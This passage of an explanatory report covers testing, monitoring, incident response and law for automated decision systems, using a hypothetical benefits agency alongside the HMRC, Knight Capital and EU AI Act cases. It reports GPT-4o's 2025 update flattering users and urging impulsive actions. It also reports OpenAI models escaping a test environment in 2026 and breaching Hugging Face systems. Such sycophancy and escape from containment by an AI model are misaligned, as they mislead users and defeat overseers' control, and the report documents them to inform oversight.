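From about 8 a.m., an internal system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large volume of shares build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit did not block new orders. Technicians searched for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such guidance, they could have stopped the trading before they understood the fault. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

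When an update to GPT-4o, then a model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, went wrong in 2025, the company had a working earlier version to return to. The withdrawal shows how a quick partial measure can precede a slower, complete one, although ChatGPT is not a decision system like the benefits agency's. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, doing so over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

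The tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company chose to rely on the favourable figures rather than the testers' impressions.

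About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Restoring the old model did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and the company gives no estimate of how many people did so.

These two cases fit the view that preparation limits harm, but they can't prove it. Knight was losing money every second, while OpenAI could take two days to watch and decide. OpenAI wrote the account of its own case and does not say that it followed a written plan.

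### Falling back on manual work

Officials can take over from a system only if there are enough of them and they still know how to do the work. Suppose a basic check takes half an hour and an official has 32 hours a week for checks. Checking all 2,000 of the benefits agency's weekly claims would take 1,000 hours, the work of about 31 officials. An agency that bought its system to save on staff is unlikely to have 31 to spare. Checking the 60 weekly claims from people with irregular pay would take 30 hours, about one official's work. The agency could therefore fall back on manual work for this group even if it could never do so for everyone.

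Britain's tax authority, HMRC, ran into trouble in 2025 when it tried to find people who still received Child Benefit after moving abroad, because it lacked experienced staff. The Home Office compared claimants with airline records, and HMRC suspended payments to those who seemed to have left. HMRC says that its staff made each decision to suspend, and by that account the matching was an advisory system. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) says that HMRC knew the records were unreliable, partly because they included people who had booked a flight and never taken it. In a pilot in 2024, experienced staff first checked tax records for signs that a person was still working in Britain, which removed 12% of the matches before HMRC suspended any payments.

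When HMRC expanded the scheme, these staff were not available. It used temporary staff, judged the employment check too complicated for them, and moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had been suspended. Once problems emerged, HMRC taught the same staff a simplified version. As a result, it had automatically restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. The simplified check was less thorough and tended to favour the claimant, but HMRC could probably have prepared it before the expansion.

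Officials also lose skills they never use. The benefits agency's random checks of 20 unflagged claims a week would keep some investigators in practice, and the agency could have other officials decide a few claims from start to finish without seeing the system's output. While decisions are being made manually, the agency should keep counting wrongful suspensions, because manual decisions can be biased too, as Amsterdam found when it examined its caseworkers.

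A contingency plan has to state when officials should take over from software that appears to work, as well as what to do when it breaks down. Canada's directive on automated decisions, in the version that Shen and colleagues quote, asks for contingency plans or backup systems in case a system is unavailable. But a system that wrongly suspends payments is still available and may be running smoothly. Shen and colleagues also say that planning a backup requires understanding the people and institutions around the model, so programmers can't write the plan alone.

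### Putting things right

By mid-October 2025, calls from claimants and letters from members of parliament had made clear that HMRC was suspending many eligible people. HMRC still opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any earlier week. It stopped opening them at the end of the month. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), later reported that about 14,400 of the 23,700 people whose cases had closed were eligible. If that week's cases were like the rest, stopping a week sooner would have spared more than 3,000 eligible people a suspension.

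HMRC then improvised a fairly quick response. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, it had apologised, allowed people to confirm their eligibility by telephone and given them four more weeks to send evidence. It also backdated the payments it restored. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the cases in which the claimant proved eligible. But it could not tell the National Audit Office how long people had waited on average for their money, because it had no data.

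The compensation figures are just as hard to interpret. By April 2026, HMRC had paid a total of £3,200 to 51 people. The low total, which HMRC cited as a sign of how claimants had fared, may also mean that few of them applied, because they had to show financial loss or distress to get anything. The benefits agency could avoid this uncertainty by calculating standard costs itself, such as interest on the missing money, and paying them without an application. People with larger losses would still need a way to claim more.

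Agencies should also prepare their letters in advance. HMRC sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, without testing it on anyone or consulting its customer service specialists. A notice about a wrongful suspension should explain what happened, when the money will arrive and whom to call. It should not ask the claimant for information the agency already has.

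Repairs take much longer if an organisation designs them after something goes wrong. *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (DEWR, 2025) reports that in December 2025, more than 17 months after the first pause, Australia's employment department had funding for compensation but was still working out how to pay it. Cancellations were still on hold, and the department intended to have human decision-makers consider each person's circumstances before any resumed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had recommended a plan for large-scale remedies as well as individual ones. Large-scale remedies suit automated decisions because a repeated software error leaves a pattern that staff can use to find the affected cases and reverse them together.

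A benefits agency can respond to a failure only if the records exist. For each decision, it needs the inputs, the score, the versions of the model and the rules, and the dates on which payment stopped and restarted. It also needs current contact details, because people who have lost their income may have moved.

Repayment cannot undo all harm. A claimant who misses six weeks of income may lose a home, and the arrears arrive too late to get it back. Even repayment on the scale of Robodebt's does not make up for years of worry. The agency should avoid irreversible steps rather than rely on a good response afterwards, for instance by continuing to pay people until an investigator has decided. HMRC made a similar change when it resumed its checks in March 2026, and now gives people a month to reply before suspending payments.

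### The agency's procedure for irregular pay

The benefits agency's procedure for this alarm fits on one page.

| Time after the alarm | Action | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 day | Rule out a counting error, and save the model, settings, data and logs | Analyst |
| Within 1 week | Stop automatic suspensions for the group, and restart payments to everyone in it whose flag is still awaiting a decision | Head of payments or deputy |
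| Within 1 week | Start checking the group's 60 claims a week by hand | Casework manager |
| Within 2 weeks | Write to everyone in the group flagged since the last sound date | Casework manager |
| Within 4 weeks | Review those flags, reverse wrong decisions and repay people | Head of investigations |
| When ready | Repair the fault and test the system before it handles the group again | Lead programmer |

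The last sound date is the latest date on which the agency has good reason to think the system still worked properly for this group. A first estimate is the last time the CUSUM chart stood at zero, which in the earlier example was week 4, just before the tax office's change. The agency must enter each error under the date of the flag, not the date of the investigator's decision six weeks later. Otherwise the review would miss about 43 honest people flagged in the first six weeks after the change. The chart can also return to zero by chance after a fault has begun, so the agency should ask the tax office what it changed and when, and start the review from the date of the change or the chart's last zero, whichever is earlier.

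The manual checks occupy about one official. In the nine weeks between the change and the stop, the system flags about 71 claims in the group, but 47 are already in the investigators' queue. The other 24 already have a decision, and a different investigator should look at them again. The investigators can clear 80 flags a week, so the review adds about a third of a week's work.

Now suppose that the agency has no procedure and takes ten weeks to respond to the alarm. Even without any great negligence, managers might spend two weeks doubting the alarm and three arguing with the provider about who is at fault. Programmers might then need three weeks to write a change that excludes the group, and the casework manager two more to find an official. Throughout this time, about 43 honest people in the group are waiting for a decision without money. Together they lose about 430 weeks of income after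 the alarm, compared with 43 under the procedure. The investigators also have 95 old decisions to reconsider instead of 24.

If the alarm turns out to be false, the procedure will have taken a few weeks of one official's time. Over four weeks, the system will also have failed to automatically suspend about three fraudulent claims, though the official may catch some of them. These losses are small enough for the head of payments to act before anyone has found the cause. Switching off the whole system would cause much greater losses, so staff would have good reason to wait for stronger evidence.

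### Who may stop the system

The head of payments and the deputy need their authority in writing. If the agency bought the system, the contract should let the agency exclude a group and copy the logs without waiting for the provider.

HMRC had no single official in charge of its scheme. At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to move the employment check and lengthen the form, and nobody formally assessed the risks. An organisation should make safeguards difficult to remove while keeping the system easy to stop.

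Expected savings are a strong reason to keep a system running. HMRC had expected to save £366 million over five years, or about £14 for every pound it spent. Its measures of success covered ineligible claims and losses prevented, but not what happened to eligible claimants. The National Audit Office concluded that this focus on fraud led HMRC to give too little thought to the people affected. The pressure to save money continued after the repairs. Marks expects lower savings than first planned, and HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel records to make up some of the difference. A longer search period was one of the unplanned changes that put wrong cases into the first expansion, though HMRC promises new safeguards this time.

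A manager who has to weigh visible savings against uncertain harm during an incident will tend to wait. The agency can make the decision easier by agreeing beforehand on the threshold for stopping the system and working out what a stop would cost. An article by a lawyer and a data scientist, published by O'Reilly (2020), recommends recording the business impact of shutting down each AI system and the names of the people who would respond. They base this advice on professional experience, including with cybersecurity incidents, and do not compare organisations that had such plans with those that did not.

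A rehearsal shows whether the plan works. Once or twice a year, someone could trigger the irregular-pay alarm on a copy of the system without warning staff, preferably while the head of payments is on holiday, so that the deputy has to find the procedure and exclude the group. Officials would check a day's claims by hand. Staff should then follow one dummy claimant until the money arrives. This could reveal a fault that a discussion would probably miss, such as payment software that keeps a claim suspended after it has been cleared.

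### Repairs that cause new faults

Knight's attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. Shen and colleagues note that a model can be corrected without retraining it completely, but that the methods for doing so need more research, especially for systems with many interacting parts. The search for a cause can also be too narrow. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem but, according to the SEC, did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

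A gradual restart limits the damage if a repair fails. When HMRC resumed its enquiries, it opened only 50 a week and had a separate team check the handling of every case. It also left out people in Northern Ireland, many of whom fly abroad and return by land through Ireland, so airline records show them leaving but not returning. In the first expansion, 744 of the 826 claimants there had proved eligible. In April, HMRC began including those who had travelled anywhere other than Ireland, after finding that they were ineligible about as often as people elsewhere in the UK. By late July, it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process. Claimants were ineligible in almost half of the 650 or so closed cases, compared with 39% in the first expansion, although most of the new cases were still open.

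While officials are handling the group's claims, the benefits agency can test its repair by doing a shadow run on the same 60 claims a week and comparing the system's flags with the officials' decisions. In four weeks, a system that has returned to its normal error rate would wrongly flag about 9 honest claims in the group, and one that still has the fault would wrongly flag about 29. Four weeks is therefore enough to tell whether the repair has worked for this group, provided the officials' decisions are sound. The agency should also run the repaired system on a sample of other claims, in case the repair has shifted errors to other claimants.

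## What does the law require before and after release?

The benefits agency has so far chosen its own tests, alarm thresholds and procedures. For a real agency, the law would settle some of these choices, depending on the country and sometimes on the kind of software. The European Union has detailed rules for many kinds of decision system, though most of these rules do not apply yet. Canada has a directive for its federal departments. The United States has separate rules for federal agencies, medical devices, banks and, in some places, employers.

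### The European AI Act and when it applies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others are standalone systems used for purposes the Act lists, including sorting job applicants, scoring people's credit, and deciding whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits. The agency's fraud system would very probably count as high-risk, since a flag stops a benefit.

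The Act covers only AI, however, and its definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt might therefore fall outside the Act if it were run in Europe, because dividing a year's income by 26 doesn't require AI. Canada's directive applies whatever the technology, so it would be more likely to cover such a scheme.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems in products to 2 August 2028. Both the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late.

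The postponement covers the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their providers and deployers must do. The articles on monitoring by providers and on incident reports are in a different chapter, which kept its start date of 2 August 2026. But these articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules for identifying those do not apply until the end of 2027. The most natural reading is that nobody has to monitor or report under these articles before then, although the regulation does not say this explicitly.

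### Testing before release in the EU

*Article 9* of the amended Act, as published by the European Commission, requires a provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The provider must repeat this throughout the system's life and take account of what monitoring reveals.

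The provider must also test the system before release, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, but the article gives no figures. Suppose the benefits agency decides that its system may flag at most 4% of honest claims. In the test it flagged 3.9%, with a 95% confidence interval that runs up to 4.4%. The system passes if the agency compares its best estimate with the limit, but fails if it compares the upper end of the interval. The agency might even choose overall accuracy as its measure, on which a system that never flags anyone scores 98%. Fixing a threshold in advance stops the provider from moving it after a bad result, but the provider can still choose a poor one.

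A provider must address only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by giving users adequate technical information. This duty probably doesn't cover a backlog in an understaffed office or a repayment rule as harsh as the Dutch one, although either can do more damage than the model's errors.

Most providers of stand-alone systems will also assess their own systems. According to the European Union's amendment, the provisions on assessment by outside bodies currently concern only the biometric systems in this group. If the agency built its own fraud system, it would provide, deploy and assess the system itself, and no outside body would have to examine it until a national authority decided to do so.

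### Trying a system on real people

The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the copy kept by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University. The Act's scheme for real-world tests originally covered only stand-alone high-risk systems, and the 2026 amendment extended it to systems in many regulated products, including medical devices. Countries may now also allow real-world tests of AI in products such as vehicles and aircraft, but they must first notify the Commission of a framework that requires an agreed plan for every test and a high level of protection for the people involved.

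A provider that tests a stand-alone system outside a supervised programme generally needs approval from an authority and informed consent from the people in the test. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Requiring consent protects people but makes a fraud system hard to test well, because dishonest claimants can refuse. The agency would then be testing mostly on honest people and would learn little about how much fraud the system catches. If a test leads the agency to suspend someone's benefits, it can reverse the suspension but not an eviction that followed from it. A shadow run, in which the agency doesn't act on the system's output, avoids that harm, though it is unclear whether it counts as real-world testing and so needs consent too.

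### Monitoring in the EU

After release, the European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. Some of this data may come from deployers. Providers must include a written monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. The plan resembles a risk register, but the article does not require alarm thresholds or named owners. The monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy and human oversight, so the agency could probably comply without counting how many claimants fell behind on rent.

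The older wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72* required the Commission to set a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for stand-alone systems. The stated benefit is that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. This is reasonable, because monitoring a sepsis model has little in common with monitoring one for benefit claims. But a provider can also write a plan with as little content as most risk sections in model cards, and without a binding template an authority will find it harder to prove that something is missing.

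Another change makes monitoring easier by letting deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. Previously the Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. The use must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate, and the organisation must protect the data and delete it afterwards. Under these conditions, the agency could measure wrongful flags by ethnic group instead of guessing ethnicity from names and addresses. The provision does not require this, and the agency would still have to get the data from claimants who may not trust it.

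Deployers have their own duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight of the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions don't mention seasonal workers, a deployer has little reason to check how the system treats them.

A deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for the benefits agency. If appeals take 12 weeks and only one wrongly flagged claimant in ten wins, the alarm for irregular pay comes about 30 weeks after the fault begins. By then, an agency that deleted its logs after 26 weeks would have none from the first month of wrongful flags. A lender may need to keep its logs for years, because it can take that long to learn whether a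 borrower repays.

### Stopping, correcting and reporting

If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. The article refers to suspending the whole system. The agency's procedure takes one group, people with irregular pay, out of automation, and the article does not mention this narrower measure. An authority might accept it if it removed the risk, but the agency would be wise to ask in advance.

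The European Commission's *Article 20* requires providers who have reason to believe that a system breaks the Act's rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the system also endangers people, providers must investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The Act also requires a design that lets a person interrupt the system. These duties do not require the agency to rehearse a stop, keep enough officials to take over, or plan how it will repay people, so it could comply with all of them and still take weeks to find someone who can check claims by hand.

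The most serious failures must be reported to the authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), covers a malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to harms that include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the reporting deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

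| Incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The agency's procedure calls for saving a copy on the first day, which makes it easier to stop the harm without destroying the evidence. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

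The agency's fault with irregular pay might not qualify for reporting. By the time the agency stops it, the system has wrongly suspended about 65 honest people, but possibly none of them suffered serious damage to health. Irregular pay is not itself a characteristic that discrimination law protects. The case for reporting would be much stronger if most of the 65 belonged to one ethnic group, but the agency would know that only if it had collected data on ethnicity.

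The European Commission could settle such questions with guidance, which it was supposed to issue by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). It does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026.

### Systems already in use

A high-risk system that was already on the market or in use before the new dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to every copy of the same design, so a company that lawfully sold one copy before the date can keep selling the system without meeting the new requirements.

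This encourages companies to leave old systems alone, even though conditions around an unchanged system can shift. Solozobov's loan model from 2008 set off the highest alarm from 2012 onwards, although nobody had changed it. A lender with such a model would have a reason not to redesign it, because duties on testing and monitoring would then apply. There are likely to be disputes over how far a provider can retrain a model on new data before its design counts as significantly changed.

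Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. If the benefits agency were in the EU and released its system today, the high-risk rules would not apply to it for more than three and a half years, unless it significantly changed the system.

### Canada's directive

Canada adopted its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Departments first fill in a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. Shen and colleagues quote the directive's main duties as amended in 2023. Before a system goes into production, the department must have processes to test the system's data for unintended bias, and must validate that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. After release, the department must monitor outcomes on a schedule for unintended results and for compliance with the law, and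 publish information on how well the system meets its objectives.

A department chooses the schedule, and that choice affects how soon it finds a fault. With its weekly chart, the benefits agency would detect the fault with irregular pay about two weeks after the extra wrongful flags began to appear in its data, but with a quarterly review it could miss the fault for three months.

The duty to have a backup plan has applied only to the two higher impact levels. A questionnaire might put the benefits agency at the second level because most suspensions end within weeks, and the agency would then not need a plan.

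Shen and colleagues examined how far an expert could verify requirements like these. Someone who has group labels can measure whether the data underrepresent a group. But no technical check can settle whether the data are fair for a particular purpose, because that is partly a legal and social question. They also spoke to officials who used the directive and a similar international checklist. The one technical gap they noted in both was too little attention to how people would work with the system. A department could therefore test its data carefully and still not learn that caseworkers confirm every case the system flags.

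### Rules in the United States

American rules depend on who uses a system and what they use it for. They change often, so any rule from 2025 or earlier may have changed since.

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements. They had to test each system in conditions close to real use, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train the staff who oversee it and offer people a way to appeal. An agency that could not comply had to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver.

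The memorandum exempted pilots if they were small, limited in time and tracked by the chief AI officer. The exemption made experiments easier but removed some protection, even though people can already lose money during a pilot. The memorandum also did not cover state governments, which run unemployment insurance, so it would not have applied to Michigan's MiDAS.

Rules for medical devices come closest to a response prepared before release. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a manufacturer might get approval to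 retrain a model on each hospital's data, provided the new version reaches a stated detection rate on a separate set of patients.

Manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed, normally within 30 days. This reporting works better for a broken pump than for a model that misses slightly more cases each year, because no single patient's outcome reveals the model's decline. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use, which suggests it had not settled on a method.

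Banks have worked with a similar cycle for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to have people who did not build a model examine its reasoning and data before use, and then to keep monitoring the model and compare its forecasts with outcomes. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge and standing to get a model changed. Government examiners visit banks regularly and can ask to see the results, a check that most of the other regimes lack. But the agencies wrote the guidance mainly to protect banks from bad models, and a model that wrongly refuses reliable borrowers may cost the bank little and never show up in its losses.

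Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and let people appeal its decisions. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over its content, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what a company must do now.

California's privacy regulator completed rules on automated decisions in September 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, must tell people beforehand, explain its use on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions, so a business can avoid them by keeping a person meaningfully involved. Separate rules require risk assessments. The rights to notice, explanation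 and opt-out help an individual who suspects a mistake, but they are less useful for detecting a slightly raised error rate in a group, which nobody can see from one decision.

### What happened in New York City

New York City offers unusually direct evidence on whether organisations comply with such rules. Since July 2023, the city has enforced Local Law 144, which allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

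The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum, so the employer may publish the 0.70 and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, and a tool that ranked people at random would score close to 1.

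For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such a tool, and the city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this definition, and outsiders cannot easily check.

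The city did little to check whether companies were complying. According to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three quarters of them.

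Rejected applicants rarely know that software ranked them, so complaints were always a poor way to enforce this law. The results suggest that the effectiveness of the EU's rules, under which most providers assess themselves, will depend heavily on how often national authorities check compliance. They do not show that testing rules fail everywhere, because a bank that expects an examiner has a stronger reason to comply than an employer who can quietly decide that the law does not apply.

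### Which incidents must someone report?

A law that requires reports only above a certain level of harm can miss a dangerous failure that happened to end well. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. California officials said that the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reports, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. As passed in 2025, California's law counted a loss of control over a model only if it caused death or injury. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models under separate rules from those for high-risk systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this breach was reportable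 in the EU but that future ones may not be. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation even when an incident is reported. It recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use.

Such a change would still leave out most decision systems, because these laws apply to the largest models. New York State's RAISE Act, for example, defines the models it covers by the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which it operates are better guides to risk. They want independent incident reporting throughout the supply chain, since the developer of a freely available model often cannot see what happens to it after release. They also call for common standards, cheaper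 reporting and clear records of conflicts of interest, because the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

Their main concern is AI agents, but the argument about size applies at least as well to the benefits agency. Its model could probably be trained on an ordinary laptop, yet it wrongly flags almost 4,000 honest claims a year. It is hard to set a reporting threshold low enough to cover such a system without sending the regulator more reports than it can handle. The regulator could require a report when a monitored error rate stays above its alarm threshold for a set number of weeks, but an agency could then avoid reporting by setting that threshold too high.

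| Regime | Before release | In use | Response | Who checks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI | Tests against thresholds the provider sets in advance | Provider follows a monitoring plan; deployer follows the instructions | Correct, withdraw or disable; suspend use if people are at risk; report serious incidents | Usually the provider itself, then national authorities | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products); 2 August 2030 for public authorities' existing systems |
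| Canada, federal departments | Impact questionnaire, bias tests and data checks | Scheduled monitoring of outcomes | Contingency plan at the two higher impact levels | The department, with outside review for most levels | Adopted in 2019; duties as amended in 2023 |
| US, federal agencies' high-impact AI | Realistic tests and an impact assessment | Monitoring for harm | Appeals; stop use if the agency cannot comply | The agency's chief AI officer | Memorandum of April 2025, with a year to comply |
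| US, medical devices | FDA review, optionally with a plan for later changes | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Changes made and tested under the approved plan | FDA | Change plans since 2022; guidance of December 2024 |
| US, banks | Review by people who did not build the model | Monitoring and comparison with outcomes | Adjust, restrict or replace the model | Internal reviewers and government examiners | Guidance of 2011 |
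| California, significant decisions | Notice and a risk assessment | Periodic review of the assessment | Explanation, and an opt-out or appeal | State privacy regulator | Duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
| New York City, hiring tools | Independent bias audit | New audit every year | None required, whatever the result | City department, mainly after complaints | Enforced since July 2023 |

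## When is testing the better tool, and when is monitoring?

Most of these laws require both testing and monitoring but let organisations decide how much effort to put into each. The benefits agency can compare the two by working out how many people each would protect from the same fault. After the tax office changes how it reports overtime, the system wrongly flags an extra 4.8 people with irregular pay each week.

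### One fault under each method

If the agency reviews the system only once a year and the fault begins just after a review, the fault lasts 52 weeks and harms about 250 people. Monitoring based on appeals raises the alarm after 14 weeks if everyone who is wrongly flagged appeals and wins. A prepared response then stops the harm within a week, after 72 people have been harmed (15 weeks at 4.8 people a week). Without preparation, the response takes ten weeks and the fault harms 115 people.

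A test on past claims would miss this fault, because the tax office had not yet changed its data. But the agency could also test the system on dummy records that report overtime in several ways. Suppose these tests find half of all such faults, and the agency repairs them before release. The other half last until the yearly review, so the expected number of people harmed per fault is 125. This is an average over many faults, since each one harms either nobody or 250 people.

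| What the agency does | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|
| Yearly review only | 250 |
| Testing, without monitoring | 125 |
| Monitoring with a ten-week response | 115 |
| Monitoring with a one-week response | 72 |
| Testing, and monitoring with a one-week response | 36 |

How good would a test have to be to match monitoring? Let c be the share of faults it catches, T the weeks until the review, D the weeks until the alarm and R the weeks the response takes. Testing alone leaves (1 − c) × 4.8 × T people harmed, and monitoring alone leaves 4.8 × (D + R). The two are equal when

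c = 1 − (D + R) / T = 1 − 15/52 ≈ 0.71

A test must therefore catch about 71% of such faults to do as well as monitoring with a prepared response, but only 54% if the response takes ten weeks. These percentages don't depend on how many people the fault harms each week, although in practice a fault that harms more people usually triggers an alarm sooner.

The 71% break-even depends on how quickly monitoring raises an alarm. If investigators decided each flag within a week, the alarm would come in week 3 and a test would have to catch 92% of faults. If only one wrongly flagged claimant in ten won an appeal, the alarm would come in week 30 and a test would have to catch only 40%. A fault that begins at a random point in the year lasts 26 weeks on average before a review finds it, which lowers the break-even to about 50%.

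The figure of 36 people harmed when both tools are used may be too low, because it assumes that monitoring detects the faults that tests miss as quickly as any others. An unusual fault can escape both. If the faults that get past the test take 30 weeks to set off an alarm, about 74 people are harmed even with both tools in use.

### Faults that change the ranking

The 14-week alarm is possible only because a programmer noted that irregular pay might cause errors. Without that note, the agency would chart only its total of wrongful flags, and the increase would take about 37 weeks to show, plus 12 weeks for the appeals. Staff would then still have to find out which claimants were affected. The yearly review would probably come before they had done so, so monitoring would protect hardly anyone and testing would be the better tool.

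If the builders flag a share f of such faults, monitoring alone leaves an average of 72f + 250(1 − f) people harmed. To match a test that catches half the faults, they must flag 70%. The hospital teams who analysed how staff gave antibiotics had foreseen the type of failure in 59% of reported incidents. At that rate, monitoring would leave about 145 people harmed, against 125 for the test. But many tests also depend on foresight, because people can only invent dummy claims for situations they have thought of. A shadow run on live claims can expose a fault that nobody foresaw, if the fault already exists.

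Testing is more valuable when harm is irreversible, but it becomes more useful than monitoring only if the harm also happens quickly. Suppose one in 20 wrongly suspended claimants loses a home, which no repayment will restore. About four people would lose their homes with monitoring alone, about six with testing alone, and about two with both, so monitoring is still the better single tool. Now suppose a fault in new software reveals the addresses of 250 claimants on its first day, and some of them are hiding from violent partners. An alarm the next morning would come too late for all 250, and only a test could have prevented the harm.

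Testing is also much better at finding faults that are visible in past data. People who are paid every four weeks get two paydays in one month of the year, and the system might mistake the second for undeclared work. The agency's records would contain many such cases. If a test catches 95% of faults like this one, the expected number of people harmed is 12, compared with 72 for monitoring.

| Kind of fault | Yearly review only | Monitoring | Testing | Both |
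|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, such as irregular pay | 250 | 72 | 125 | 36 |
| Not flagged by anyone | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| All the harm on the first day | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Visible in past data | 250 | 72 | 12 | 4 |

### Costs, delay and candour

Besides the number of people harmed, a regulator has to consider what each tool costs, whether it delays a useful system, and how much it depends on builders being honest.

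| Criterion | Testing before release | Monitoring of named risks |
|---|---|---|
| Harms it can find | Faults that exist before release | Harms the builders foresaw, including those that arise later |
| Who bears the harm meanwhile | Nobody suffers from the system, but people wait for its benefits | People the system treats wrongly until someone stops it |
| Cost | Mostly before release, and again after each change | Continues for as long as the system runs |
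| Delay | Weeks or months | Almost none |
| Dependence on candour | Builders can choose easy tests or hide bad results | Builders write the list of risks |
| Outside checking | An outsider with the system and the data can repeat a test | An outsider needs continuing access to live records and affected people |

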